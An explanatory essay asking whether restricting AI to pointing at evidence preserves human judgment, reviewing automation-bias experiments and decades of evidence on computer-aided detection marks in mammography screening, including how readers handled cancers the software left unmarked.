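# Does restricting AI to pointing rather than concluding actually preserve human judgment?

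## Pointing, concluding and what it means to preserve judgment

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In a screening programme, a reader, usually a radiologist or a trained radiographer, examines it and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Software can assist the reader in two ways. It can circle a small cluster of bright specks without comment, so that the reader has to work out whether they matter. Or it can display "probably malignant, recall", which leaves the reader to agree or disagree.

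A pointing output, such as the circle, directs attention to a place, an item or a piece of evidence without stating what to conclude. Concluding outputs include the displayed verdict, categories, scores for a whole case and recommended actions. Advocates of pointing hope that people who still have to draw the conclusion will keep exercising their own judgment, and so will catch the software's mistakes. Whether they do depends largely on what happens when the circle is in the wrong place, or when the software doesn't circle a cancer.

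The oldest commercial example is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Mammogram readers have had it since 1998. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the reader first interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the marks (also called prompts), checks for anything overlooked, and revises the assessment if necessary. The designers intended the marks as cues for attention and left the diagnosis to the reader.

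### The range of outputs

Between a bare mark and a verdict there are several intermediate forms, and a few lie beyond either end.

| Output | On a mammogram | What remains for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results | Earlier images that resemble this one | Compare them, find the relevant feature, conclude |
| Marked region | A circle around a spot | Judge the spot and search the rest of the image |
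| Marked region with a score | The circle plus "78 out of 100" | Accept or discount the score, search the rest |
| Score for the whole case | "9 out of 10" | Find the reason, decide on recall |
| Recommendation | "Recall" | Agree or overrule |
| Action | The output counts as one reader's vote | Nothing, unless somebody reviews it |

Many current products fall in the middle rows, often in more than one. MammoScreen 4, listed by Innolitics in its catalogue of devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, marks individual findings and gives a suspicion score to each finding, each breast and the mammogram as a whole. According to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Lunit INSIGHT MMG gives each breast a malignancy score from 0 to 100% and adds heatmap marks only if the score is 10% or higher. The same article describes a Norwegian research model that outlines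 a square in each view and colours it green, yellow, orange or red, so a red square both marks an area and gives a verdict on it.

Even when an AI shows no marks, a reader can sometimes infer roughly how it scored the exam. The program Transpara grades each exam from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of exams at each grade, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* used the vendor's default settings, which show marks only on exams graded 8 to 10. If both descriptions hold for the same installation, about seven exams in ten show no marks, and a reader who knows the setting can infer "low risk" from an unmarked image.

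MammoSightAI is harder to classify as pointing or concluding. It tags suspicious exams so that they move up the reader's worklist, which its description, also on Innolitics, calls "passive notification only". The tag points to a patient in a queue, but the software has to assess the whole case to assign it. At the concluding end of the range, Dembrower and colleagues replaced the second of two radiologists with AI in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises. So the word "advisory" on a product's label is a poor guide to what its users are responding to.

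### Errors of omission and commission

Two measures describe how well a person or program separates cancers from normal cases. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall. Recalling more women tends to raise sensitivity but lower specificity. A reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

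Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and reasoning for oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as over-reliance on automated recommendations, which seems to exclude software that recommends nothing. Alberdi and colleagues use a wider definition that suits pointing outputs better, in which a person makes more errors with the device than without it. These are either commission errors, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot, or omission errors, as when a reader misses a cancer because the software did not mark it.

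In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) separated the two in a laboratory. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They also had to press a button at each of 100 events, when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It displayed nothing for six events and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

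Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directives, although their instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

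For the question of pointing, the two numbers carry different weight. This aid recommended actions, so the 65% is evidence about concluding outputs. The 41% reaches further. On those six events the aid displayed nothing, and a pure pointing aid that missed the same events would have looked exactly the same. (The students had grown used to recommendations rather than marks, which may have deepened their dependence.)

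Omission errors were also harder to reduce. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka varied whether participants worked alone or in pairs, whether their training told them to verify every directive, and whether the word "Verify" appeared on the screen. None of this reduced omissions. Explaining both kinds of error in advance cut the number of wrong directives that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions.

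Professionals have shown similar behaviour to students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experts as well as novices showed complacency, and that simple practice did not remove it.

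### Three claims inside "preserving judgment"

"Preserving human judgment" covers at least three claims, and each needs its own test.

One meaning of preserving judgment is that people do no worse when the AI is wrong than they would have done unaided. Testing this requires cases where the AI fails, including cases where it displays nothing, and readings of those same cases without the AI. Over-reliance, strictly defined, means doing worse than that unaided baseline. The usual definition, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports it, is accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision inappropriately. This is looser because it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone.

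Two radiology experiments show why the baseline matters. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong; for very experienced readers the figures were 82% and 46%. But every image came with a suggestion, so we don't know how these readers would have rated the wrongly labelled images without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings of brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of harmless cases that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change. The study had only nine readers,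 so the estimate is rough, but it shows that marks, too, can produce commission errors.

Another claim is that people stay able to do the task without the AI. Alberdi and colleagues trace the worry that they won't to Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that industrial automation left operators with the rare, critical interventions but took away the daily practice those interventions required. Testing the claim requires withdrawing the aid and comparing people's performance with their own earlier performance, or with that of colleagues who never had the aid. A short laboratory study cannot settle this, because a reader may handle the software's errors well this year and still lose the habit of unaided search over several years.

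The remaining claim is that people, and not the AI, determine the outcome. An experimenter can test this by changing the AI's output for the same case and checking whether the decision changes. The tool is meant to change some decisions. If a mark leads a reader to a lesion she had overlooked, and she then judges the lesion on its own features, the judgment is still hers. The problem arises when she treats the mark itself as evidence. One reader quoted by Alberdi and colleagues said of a case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that, having seen the prompt, they would probably recall the woman.

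Software can even decide a case without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a reader working without the software sees an ambiguous spot and recalls the woman to be safe. If the same reader knows that the software's marks come next, she may provisionally write "no recall" and wait. If no mark appears, that decision stands. She has followed the prescribed procedure and reversed nothing, but expecting a mark and then not seeing one decided the case. Alberdi and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and it would be very hard to detect from records of changed decisions.

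### Why average accuracy tests none of them

Most evaluations report whether people were more accurate with the AI than without it, averaged over all cases. Let *p* be the share of cases on which the AI fails, *g* the gain in accuracy when it works, and *h* the loss when it fails. The change in average accuracy is then

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *h*.

If *p* is small, the average can rise even when *h* is very large, as it did in the flight experiment. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 without it. Going by the separate means that Skitka gives, accuracy with the aid was about 13 percentage points higher on the 88 events where it worked and about 52 points lower on the 12 where it failed. The aided group responded correctly to fewer than half of those 12 events, while the unaided group got nearly all of them right. If behaviour had stayed the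 same, the overall advantage would have disappeared only once the aid failed on about one event in five.

An average effect of zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnostic quality rose where the AI's predictions were confident and fell where they were uncertain.

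A fall in average accuracy would not prove that people had stopped thinking, either. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who adds the AI's evidence to her own as if the two were independent. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already holds, and β the weight she gives the AI, with 1 meaning no discount. When λ exceeds 1 − β/2, which is one half at full trust (β = 1), a more capable AI can make her less accurate. She still weighs all the evidence, but she counts more of it twice.

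The average barely measures retained skill or control over the outcome. Researchers measure it with the AI switched on, so a person who copied a very accurate AI every time would score very well without deciding anything, and might have forgotten how to decide.

### Four views

Four positions recur in the argument over whether to restrict AI to pointing.

The usual argument for the restriction is that pointing protects judgment, because the person still has to examine the evidence and draw the conclusion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, gives this argument some support, since written AI reasoning increased over-reliance while highlighting passages had no notable effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing raters evidence without a verdict also helped them when the AI's judgment was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong.

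Critics reply that choosing what to mark is already a conclusion, because software that marks three spots on an image has in effect cleared the rest. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which readers were less likely to catch a cancer when the software left it unmarked. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that "complacency" is too simple an explanation, because people may also search less when they have false marks to check, or demand stronger signs before acting on a spot the software left unmarked.

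A third view is that the type of output matters less than how it is displayed and the order in which people work. For instance, the reader might commit to an answer first, or have to ask for help before seeing it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) found hints that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they have requested it. However, the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of order on diagnostic quality.

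The last view is that withholding conclusions does more harm than good. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who made every decision themselves were significantly less accurate when they could not see the AI's assessment. The most accurate policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about. The model of Kong and colleagues leads to a similar rule, which is to hide a weak AI's signal, show a middling one's, and let the AI decide once it is strong enough.

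## Computer marks on mammograms in American practice

The longest test of a pointing-only system took place in ordinary American clinics. It began on 26 June 1998, when the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, the first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography. Clinics still used film, so staff had to scan each mammogram before the software could search it for areas to mark.

The case for approval depended on the radiologist completing the initial reading before seeing the software's marks. The statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes marks used in this order to help minimise "observational oversights". A radiologist can miss a cancer by not noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. The marks were for cancers she had not noticed. If she really has finished her own reading, the software does no harm by leaving a cancer unmarked, because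 she has already searched as thoroughly as she would have without it. The only drawback is the false marks, which take time to check and may lead to needless recalls.

That argument holds only if radiologists do the first reading as carefully as they would if no software followed it. The FDA assumed this in its approval statement, and it used almost the same words when it approved a rival product, MammoReader, in January 2002.

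False marks were very common. Early programs put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, while radiologists found only four or five cancers per 1,000 women. Even if CAD raised the number of cancers found by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer. *P970058 S002*, a copy of an FDA record, shows that by January 1999 the agency had approved the manufacturer's new ImageChecker software, which cut the number of extraneous marks.

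### Payment and adoption

In 2001 radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to cover it, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the increase in use to Medicare's payment.

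Clinics had a financial incentive to buy systems that mark mammograms. In 2007 a system cost between $50,000 and $175,000, and Medicare paid about $20 extra for each mammogram read with one, according to California Healthline's *Study*. At that rate, a clinic would recover the purchase price after roughly 2,500 to 8,750 mammograms, leaving aside running costs.

Money was not the only reason radiologists used CAD. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, quotes an editorial by Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Berry noted that manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment, that readers found the marks comforting, and that relying on the marks or their absence might be an effective defence in a malpractice suit. Such a defence conflicts with the idea of a tool that only points, because if a radiologist can defend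 a missed cancer by showing that the software left it unmarked, she has a reason to treat an unmarked image as evidence of health.

### Readings recorded before and after the marks

Much of the early support for CAD came from studies that followed the approved procedure exactly, with radiologists recording a decision before and after they saw the marks. Two radiologists at a centre in Plano, Texas, read the mammograms of 12,860 women this way. They found 41 cancers before seeing the marks and eight more afterwards, an increase of 20%, according to CancerNetwork.

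*Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) reported a smaller gain from a larger sample of 21,349 mammograms at the Mayo Clinic. The radiologists recalled 2,101 women on their first reading, and 105 of these had cancer. After looking at the computer's marks, they recalled another 199 women and found eight more cancers, an increase of 7.62%. The extra recalls found cancer nearly as often as the original ones, in about one woman in 25 compared with one in 20. On these figures alone, CAD looks worth buying.

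But under this design the second total cannot be lower than the first, because Morton and colleagues added what the radiologists found after seeing the marks to what they had found alone. Any harm from the software would have to occur during the first reading, when a radiologist who knows that marks are coming may search less thoroughly. The study has no comparison group of radiologists working without the software.

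Invented numbers show how misleading this could be. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and a radiologist without CAD would find 80 of the cancers. Because she expects the marks, she searches a little less carefully and finds 72. The marks then lead her to six more. A before-and-after study would record a rise from 72 to 78, or about 8%, even though she would have found 80 without CAD. Of the eight cancers she missed by searching less carefully, the study would count six as gains from CAD and omit the other two, because it counts only cancers that somebody found.

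The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Radiologists who know that researchers are recording their first answer may read more carefully than usual, which would leave fewer missed cancers for the marks to help them find.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many unmarked cancers radiologists would have to miss to cancel the software's benefit. In the Mayo study, the software correctly marked 86 of the 113 cancers, so the radiologists found the other 27 without its help. Radiologists would be most likely to miss these cancers if they started to rely on the marks. Missing eight of the 27, or 30%, would have canceled the whole gain. The students in Skitka's flight simulator missed a larger share of unannounced events, though their task was very different. The margin was wider in Plano, where the radiologists found nine unmarked cancers and would have had to miss eight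 of them.

Another early estimate used a method that could not show losses. Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, started with 500 cancers, of which radiologists had found 377 and missed 123. They added the 80 missed cancers that the software had marked to the 377, and calculated that CAD would raise sensitivity from 75.4% to 91.4%. The calculation assumes that radiologists would act on the mark in all 80 cases and would still find all of the original 377.

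### Comparisons across whole practices

Researchers can detect a less careful first reading only by comparing radiologists who have CAD with radiologists who don't. Three large American studies made this comparison using data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammograms to cancer registries. All three counted a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it within about a year of a mammogram that the radiologist had read as normal.

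Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the 2007 and 2011 studies. Other researchers published the 2015 study, which covered digital mammograms.

| | Fenton, 2007 | Fenton, 2011 | Digital study, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years covered | 1998–2002 | 1998–2006 | 2003–2009 |
| Mammograms | 429,345 | 1.6 million | 625,625 |
| Facilities | 43, of which 7 adopted CAD | 90, of which 25 adopted CAD | 66 |
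| Figures below compare | Before and after adoption | Before and after adoption | Without and with CAD |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% | No significant change | 87.3% → 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.9% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% → 13.2% | 8.4% → 8.9% | 9.1% → 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 → 4.20 | 3.6 → 3.2 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

Radiologists in the 2007 study clearly responded to the marks. Once their facilities installed the ImageChecker, they recalled almost a third more women and did 20% more biopsies, but found practically the same number of cancers. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer. Sensitivity rose, but this could easily have been due to chance, since only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer.

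The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) also rose, from 28% before adoption to 37% afterwards. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cases never become dangerous. A likely reason for the rise is that the software was good at marking calcifications, the bright specks that often accompany DCIS. Whether this is a benefit depends on how many of those women would otherwise have developed invasive cancer, which the study could not show.

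Fenton told Yee that he repeated the work because the first study had covered few facilities, when CAD was first being adopted. The 2011 study included 7,722 women with cancer, 1,013 of whom had been screened with CAD, according to NEJM Clinician. The increase in recalls was much smaller this time but still statistically significant. Specificity rose slightly over the same years at facilities that never bought CAD, according to Health Imaging's *JNCI*.

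CAD probably didn't cause the fall in cancers found, from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that the odds of finding a cancer were about the same with and without CAD (an odds ratio of 1.01) after the researchers adjusted for the women's characteristics, their use of hormone therapy and the year. Radiologists with CAD also didn't find invasive tumours at a smaller size or an earlier stage than those without it.

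Defenders of CAD objected that the data were out of date. In *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast imaging consultancy in San Diego, pointed out that the 2011 study used film mammograms and that newer software displayed fewer false marks. The 2015 study partly answered this objection. All of its mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the results. Radiologists with CAD no longer recalled more women than those without it, either because the software had improved or because they had learned to dismiss its marks, but they didn't find more cancers.

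The most worrying result in the 2015 study concerns 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it. After adjustment, the odds of catching a given cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves rules out the explanation that weaker radiologists chose to use CAD. The result also fits the reader experiments in which people overlooked cancers that the software had left unmarked.

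This result is still fragile. The interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference, and the researchers advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The 107 radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those as in the study's other unaided readings, they contained roughly 225 cancers, so the figure of 89.6% is based on about two dozen missed cancers. Across the whole study, non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of mammograms read with CAD but only 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, but in the comparison of the 107 they did not adjust for breast density, which makes cancers harder to see. They also could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more often on difficult cases.

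The studies make a large benefit from CAD unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that it made radiologists worse. Fenton thought they were enough to decide whether Medicare should pay for CAD. In a comment published with MDedge's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*, he called on Congress to rescind coverage.

### A dispute about sensitivity

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that both of Fenton's studies understated the benefit of CAD because of how they counted missed cancers. If a radiologist without CAD overlooks a slow-growing tumour and nobody diagnoses it within a year, the study counts the woman as healthy and the reading as correct. A radiologist with CAD might have caught the same tumour, which the study would then have counted as a cancer.

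Levman imagines a centre that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women learn they have cancer after a normal mammogram. Its sensitivity is 800/1,000, or 80%. CAD then finds 100 more tumours that would otherwise have gone undetected until a later round of screening. Sensitivity becomes 900/1,100, or 81.8%, so a 12.5% increase in cancers found appears as a gain of 1.8 percentage points. Counting those 100 tumours as misses in the period before CAD would have made the earlier sensitivity 800/1,100, or 72.7%.

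Levman's arithmetic is right and is a good reason not to rely on the sensitivity figures in Fenton's studies. But in his example CAD sharply increases the number of cancers found, which did not happen in the real data. He recommends judging CAD by the number of cancers found in the first round of screening after its introduction, because a more sensitive method leaves fewer cancers to find in later rounds. The 2007 study comes close to that test, since its facilities had used CAD for an average of only 18 months. Their detection rate rose from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000.

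That second figure is imprecise, however. Its confidence interval runs from 3.51 to 4.98, and a gain as large as the one in Plano would have produced a rate at the top of that range. The 2015 study is more precise and makes a 20% gain look implausible, though it covers many years beyond the first round. Neither study rules out a gain of 7 or 8%, which is what Morton and colleagues reported. The before-and-after studies and the population studies therefore conflict less than the argument between their supporters suggests, because both are compatible with a small benefit or none.

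### CAD in place of a second reader

The best favourable evidence comes from England, where two people normally read each mammogram. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert and colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two without it. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28, so nearly all the women had their mammograms read both ways. When two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers decided, as NEJM Clinician explains.

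The two methods together found 227 cancers among the women who had both. Double reading found 199 of them and single reading with CAD found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

This comparison is better than the American ones in an important respect, because single readers who relied on the marks and searched carelessly would have found fewer cancers than the pairs. Pairs of readers typically find between 4% and 13% more cancers than one reader, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*. If that held at these centres, CAD helped a single reader about as much as a second reader would have.

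That last step is an inference, because no group of women had a single reader without CAD. The two methods also found partly different cancers. The totals imply that both found 170, only double reading found another 29, and only single reading with CAD found another 28. Some of this difference is the ordinary variation between any two readings of an image. Some of the 29 may be cancers that the single reader passed over because they had no mark, but the totals aren't enough to work out how many.

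A large American practice also reported good results. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) describes Matthew Gromet's comparison of single reading, single reading with CAD and double reading, which covered 231,221 mammograms at Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina. Levman lists CAD's gain in sensitivity over a single reader as 9%. But when 24 radiologists at an academic practice read 115,571 mammograms, about half of them with CAD, neither their recall rate nor the number of cancers they found changed appreciably. Comparisons from a single practice depend heavily on who works there, and there was little other evidence. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, had to exclude 49 of the 53 articles read in full.

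### Whether radiologists read first

The FDA's reasoning depended on radiologists finishing their own reading before they looked at the marks. None of the three population studies checked whether they did. For the 2007 study, the registries asked each facility when it had installed CAD and what share of its mammograms it read with it. Six of the seven facilities that had adopted CAD answered 100%, and the other answered 80%. The 2011 study assumed that facilities used CAD on every mammogram after installing it. The 2015 study's data showed which mammograms radiologists had read with CAD, but not when they had looked at the marks.

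Fenton suspected that how radiologists used CAD mattered. He told Yee that radiologists in everyday practice don't always use it as strictly as those following a study protocol. That might explain why CAD looked better in Plano and at the Mayo Clinic than it did across dozens of ordinary facilities. A radiologist with a long list of mammograms can save time by going straight to the marks, and Medicare paid whether or not she found anything extra.

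A less worrying explanation for the flat results is that radiologists ignored the marks. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) reports an experiment in which CAD had no significant effect on radiologists' diagnostic decisions. People who have dismissed thousands of false marks may well dismiss a true one. If they did ignore the marks, their judgment survived, but the software was a waste of money, and by 2015 it was costing American insurers and taxpayers more than $400 million a year.

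These explanations predict different mistakes. Radiologists who ignore the marks should miss marked and unmarked cancers about as often as they would without CAD, whereas radiologists who rely on the marks should miss more of the unmarked ones. The population studies can't distinguish between the explanations, because they did not report which cancers the software had marked.

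## What readers did with cancers the computer left unmarked

A British trial can help show whether readers ignore the marks or depend on them, because its researchers knew which cancers the software had marked. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) tested 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians on 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Screening had caught 40 of the cancers. The original readers had overlooked the other 20, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening round.

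Each reader read every case twice, in random order and at least a week apart, once with the ImageChecker's marks on a printout and once without. Unlike the radiologists in Plano and at the Mayo Clinic, these readers recorded only one decision per reading, and when they had the marks, they recorded it after seeing them. If having the software made them search less carefully, the results would therefore reflect any loss of accuracy.

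On average the marks made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without them, and specificity barely changed. Taylor and colleagues also tested a set of 120 cases that should have favoured the software. A reader had previously missed each of the 44 cancers in the set, and the researchers had given preference to cancers that the software marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

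The simplest explanation is that the readers ignored the marks. To check this, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, divided the results for the 180 cases by what the software had displayed.

| Readers' errors | Without CAD | With CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a cancer that the software marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Missed a cancer that the software left unmarked | 57.1% | 59.4% |
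| Recalled a normal case with marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Recalled a normal case without marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant on its own, so the software's clearest effect was on decisions about healthy women whose mammograms it had left unmarked. But decisions about cancers also followed the marks. On marked cancers, readers were right with CAD and wrong without it 147 times, and the reverse 113 times. On unmarked cancers, the corresponding counts were 73 and 89. If the marks had no influence, a contrast this large would occur about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the test treats the decisions as independent when the same 50 people were judging the same 60 cancers. The marks seem to have helped with some cancers and hurt with others, and neither effect is visible in the average.

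### A test set full of software errors

The trial included only about 15 cancers that the software failed to mark, too few to study closely. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. It had marked only harmless places in 11 others and displayed nothing in the remaining nine. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD. Nobody told them that the software would do much worse than before.

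Readers using CAD recalled 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to review the same cases without CAD. This group recalled 68%. The last column of the table below shows the odds of a recall with CAD divided by the odds without it.

| Cases | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Odds ratio |
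| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, no marks anywhere | 9 | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Six senior readers from the second group examined them again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the 30 could not be seen. Four of those six were in cases without marks. When the researchers left all six out, the gap in the first row narrowed to 33% against 54%. The gap was still statistically significant, but it now depended on five cancers.

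The lack of randomisation is a bigger problem. Alberdi and colleagues only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Without the six doubtful cancers, the odds ratio in the first row rises to 0.42, close to the 0.47 for marked cancers and for normal cases without marks. A group that was generally more reluctant to recall women would produce much the same figures. The experiment by itself therefore can't show that missing marks made readers miss cancers, though it is often easy to read that way.

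The test set was also enriched, with cancer in half the women, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. The software missed two thirds of these cancers. The high share of cancers can't explain the difference between the groups, since both read the same cases. The software's failure rate might, because these readers had learned from the trial that the program was sensitive and may have trusted it accordingly. Few seem to have noticed that it was now missing more cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

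### The same radiologists, with and without marks

Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal groups in 2006 by having 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the radiologists identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year when they worked without CAD, and 62% when they worked with it. They found marked cancers about equally often (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it), but the figure for unmarked cancers dropped from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. Cancers that appeared in the second year showed a similar pattern, and the contrast between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant in both years.

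This is better evidence than the 2004 experiment. If CAD had only made the radiologists more reluctant to recall patients, they should also have found fewer of the marked cancers. Taplin concluded that the radiologists may have been deferring to the software, and that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

An earlier study, *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), varied the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists read 120 cases in five versions, one with no marks and four that combined a high or low share of abnormalities marked (90% or 50%) with few or many false marks (0.5 or 2 per image). The best marks improved the radiologists' accuracy, and accuracy fell as the marks got worse. With poorer marks, the radiologists also missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

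Not every experiment found a loss. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms of women who had since developed cancer, mixed with normal ones. They identified cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD, up from 32.2%, even though the software had marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. But they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. The odds of a recall rose by about half in both groups. CAD seems to have made these radiologists readier to recall women without making them better at distinguishing those with cancer from those without it. This is the reverse of the 2004 result, and it suggests that CAD raises or lowers sensitivity partly by changing how much suspicion a reader needs before recalling anyone.

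### Searching less, or explaining a spot away

A missing mark could lead to a missed cancer in two ways. Readers might search a mammogram less carefully when the software has marked nothing on it, and so never notice the cancer. Or they might notice a doubtful spot, see that it has no mark, and decide it is harmless. In the second case, readers are using a detection aid for diagnosis, because they rely on it to classify a spot they have already found.

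Direct evidence of this second use comes from researchers who spent about a month watching readers, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asking them to think aloud. Some readers cited the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient. They also came to believe they knew which features the software would mark, and often predicted a mark before checking. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues call it plausible that readers searched less carefully, but report no evidence of this in the trial or the follow-up.

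A later analysis of individual features complicates this. Readers in the trial had drawn every feature that concerned them on a diagram and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) analyzed these drawings for the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert had identified 82 cancerous features on those mammograms. When readers had CAD, they drew the features it left unmarked 4.7 percentage points less often and rated them as suspicious 3.7 points less often. They drew the features it marked correctly 1.6 points more often and rated them as suspicious 2.0 points more often.

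Readers who drew fewer of the unmarked features may have seen fewer of them, which would fit less careful searching. But a reader who sees a feature and dismisses it may not bother to draw it. The drawings alone don't show which happened, and finding out where readers looked requires eye-tracking.

A reader can recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere on the image, and most studies count that as a success. If CAD had changed how often this happened, the trial's figures for whole cases would be misleading. In this analysis of the same database, it happened in about 13.5% of recalls. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without it.

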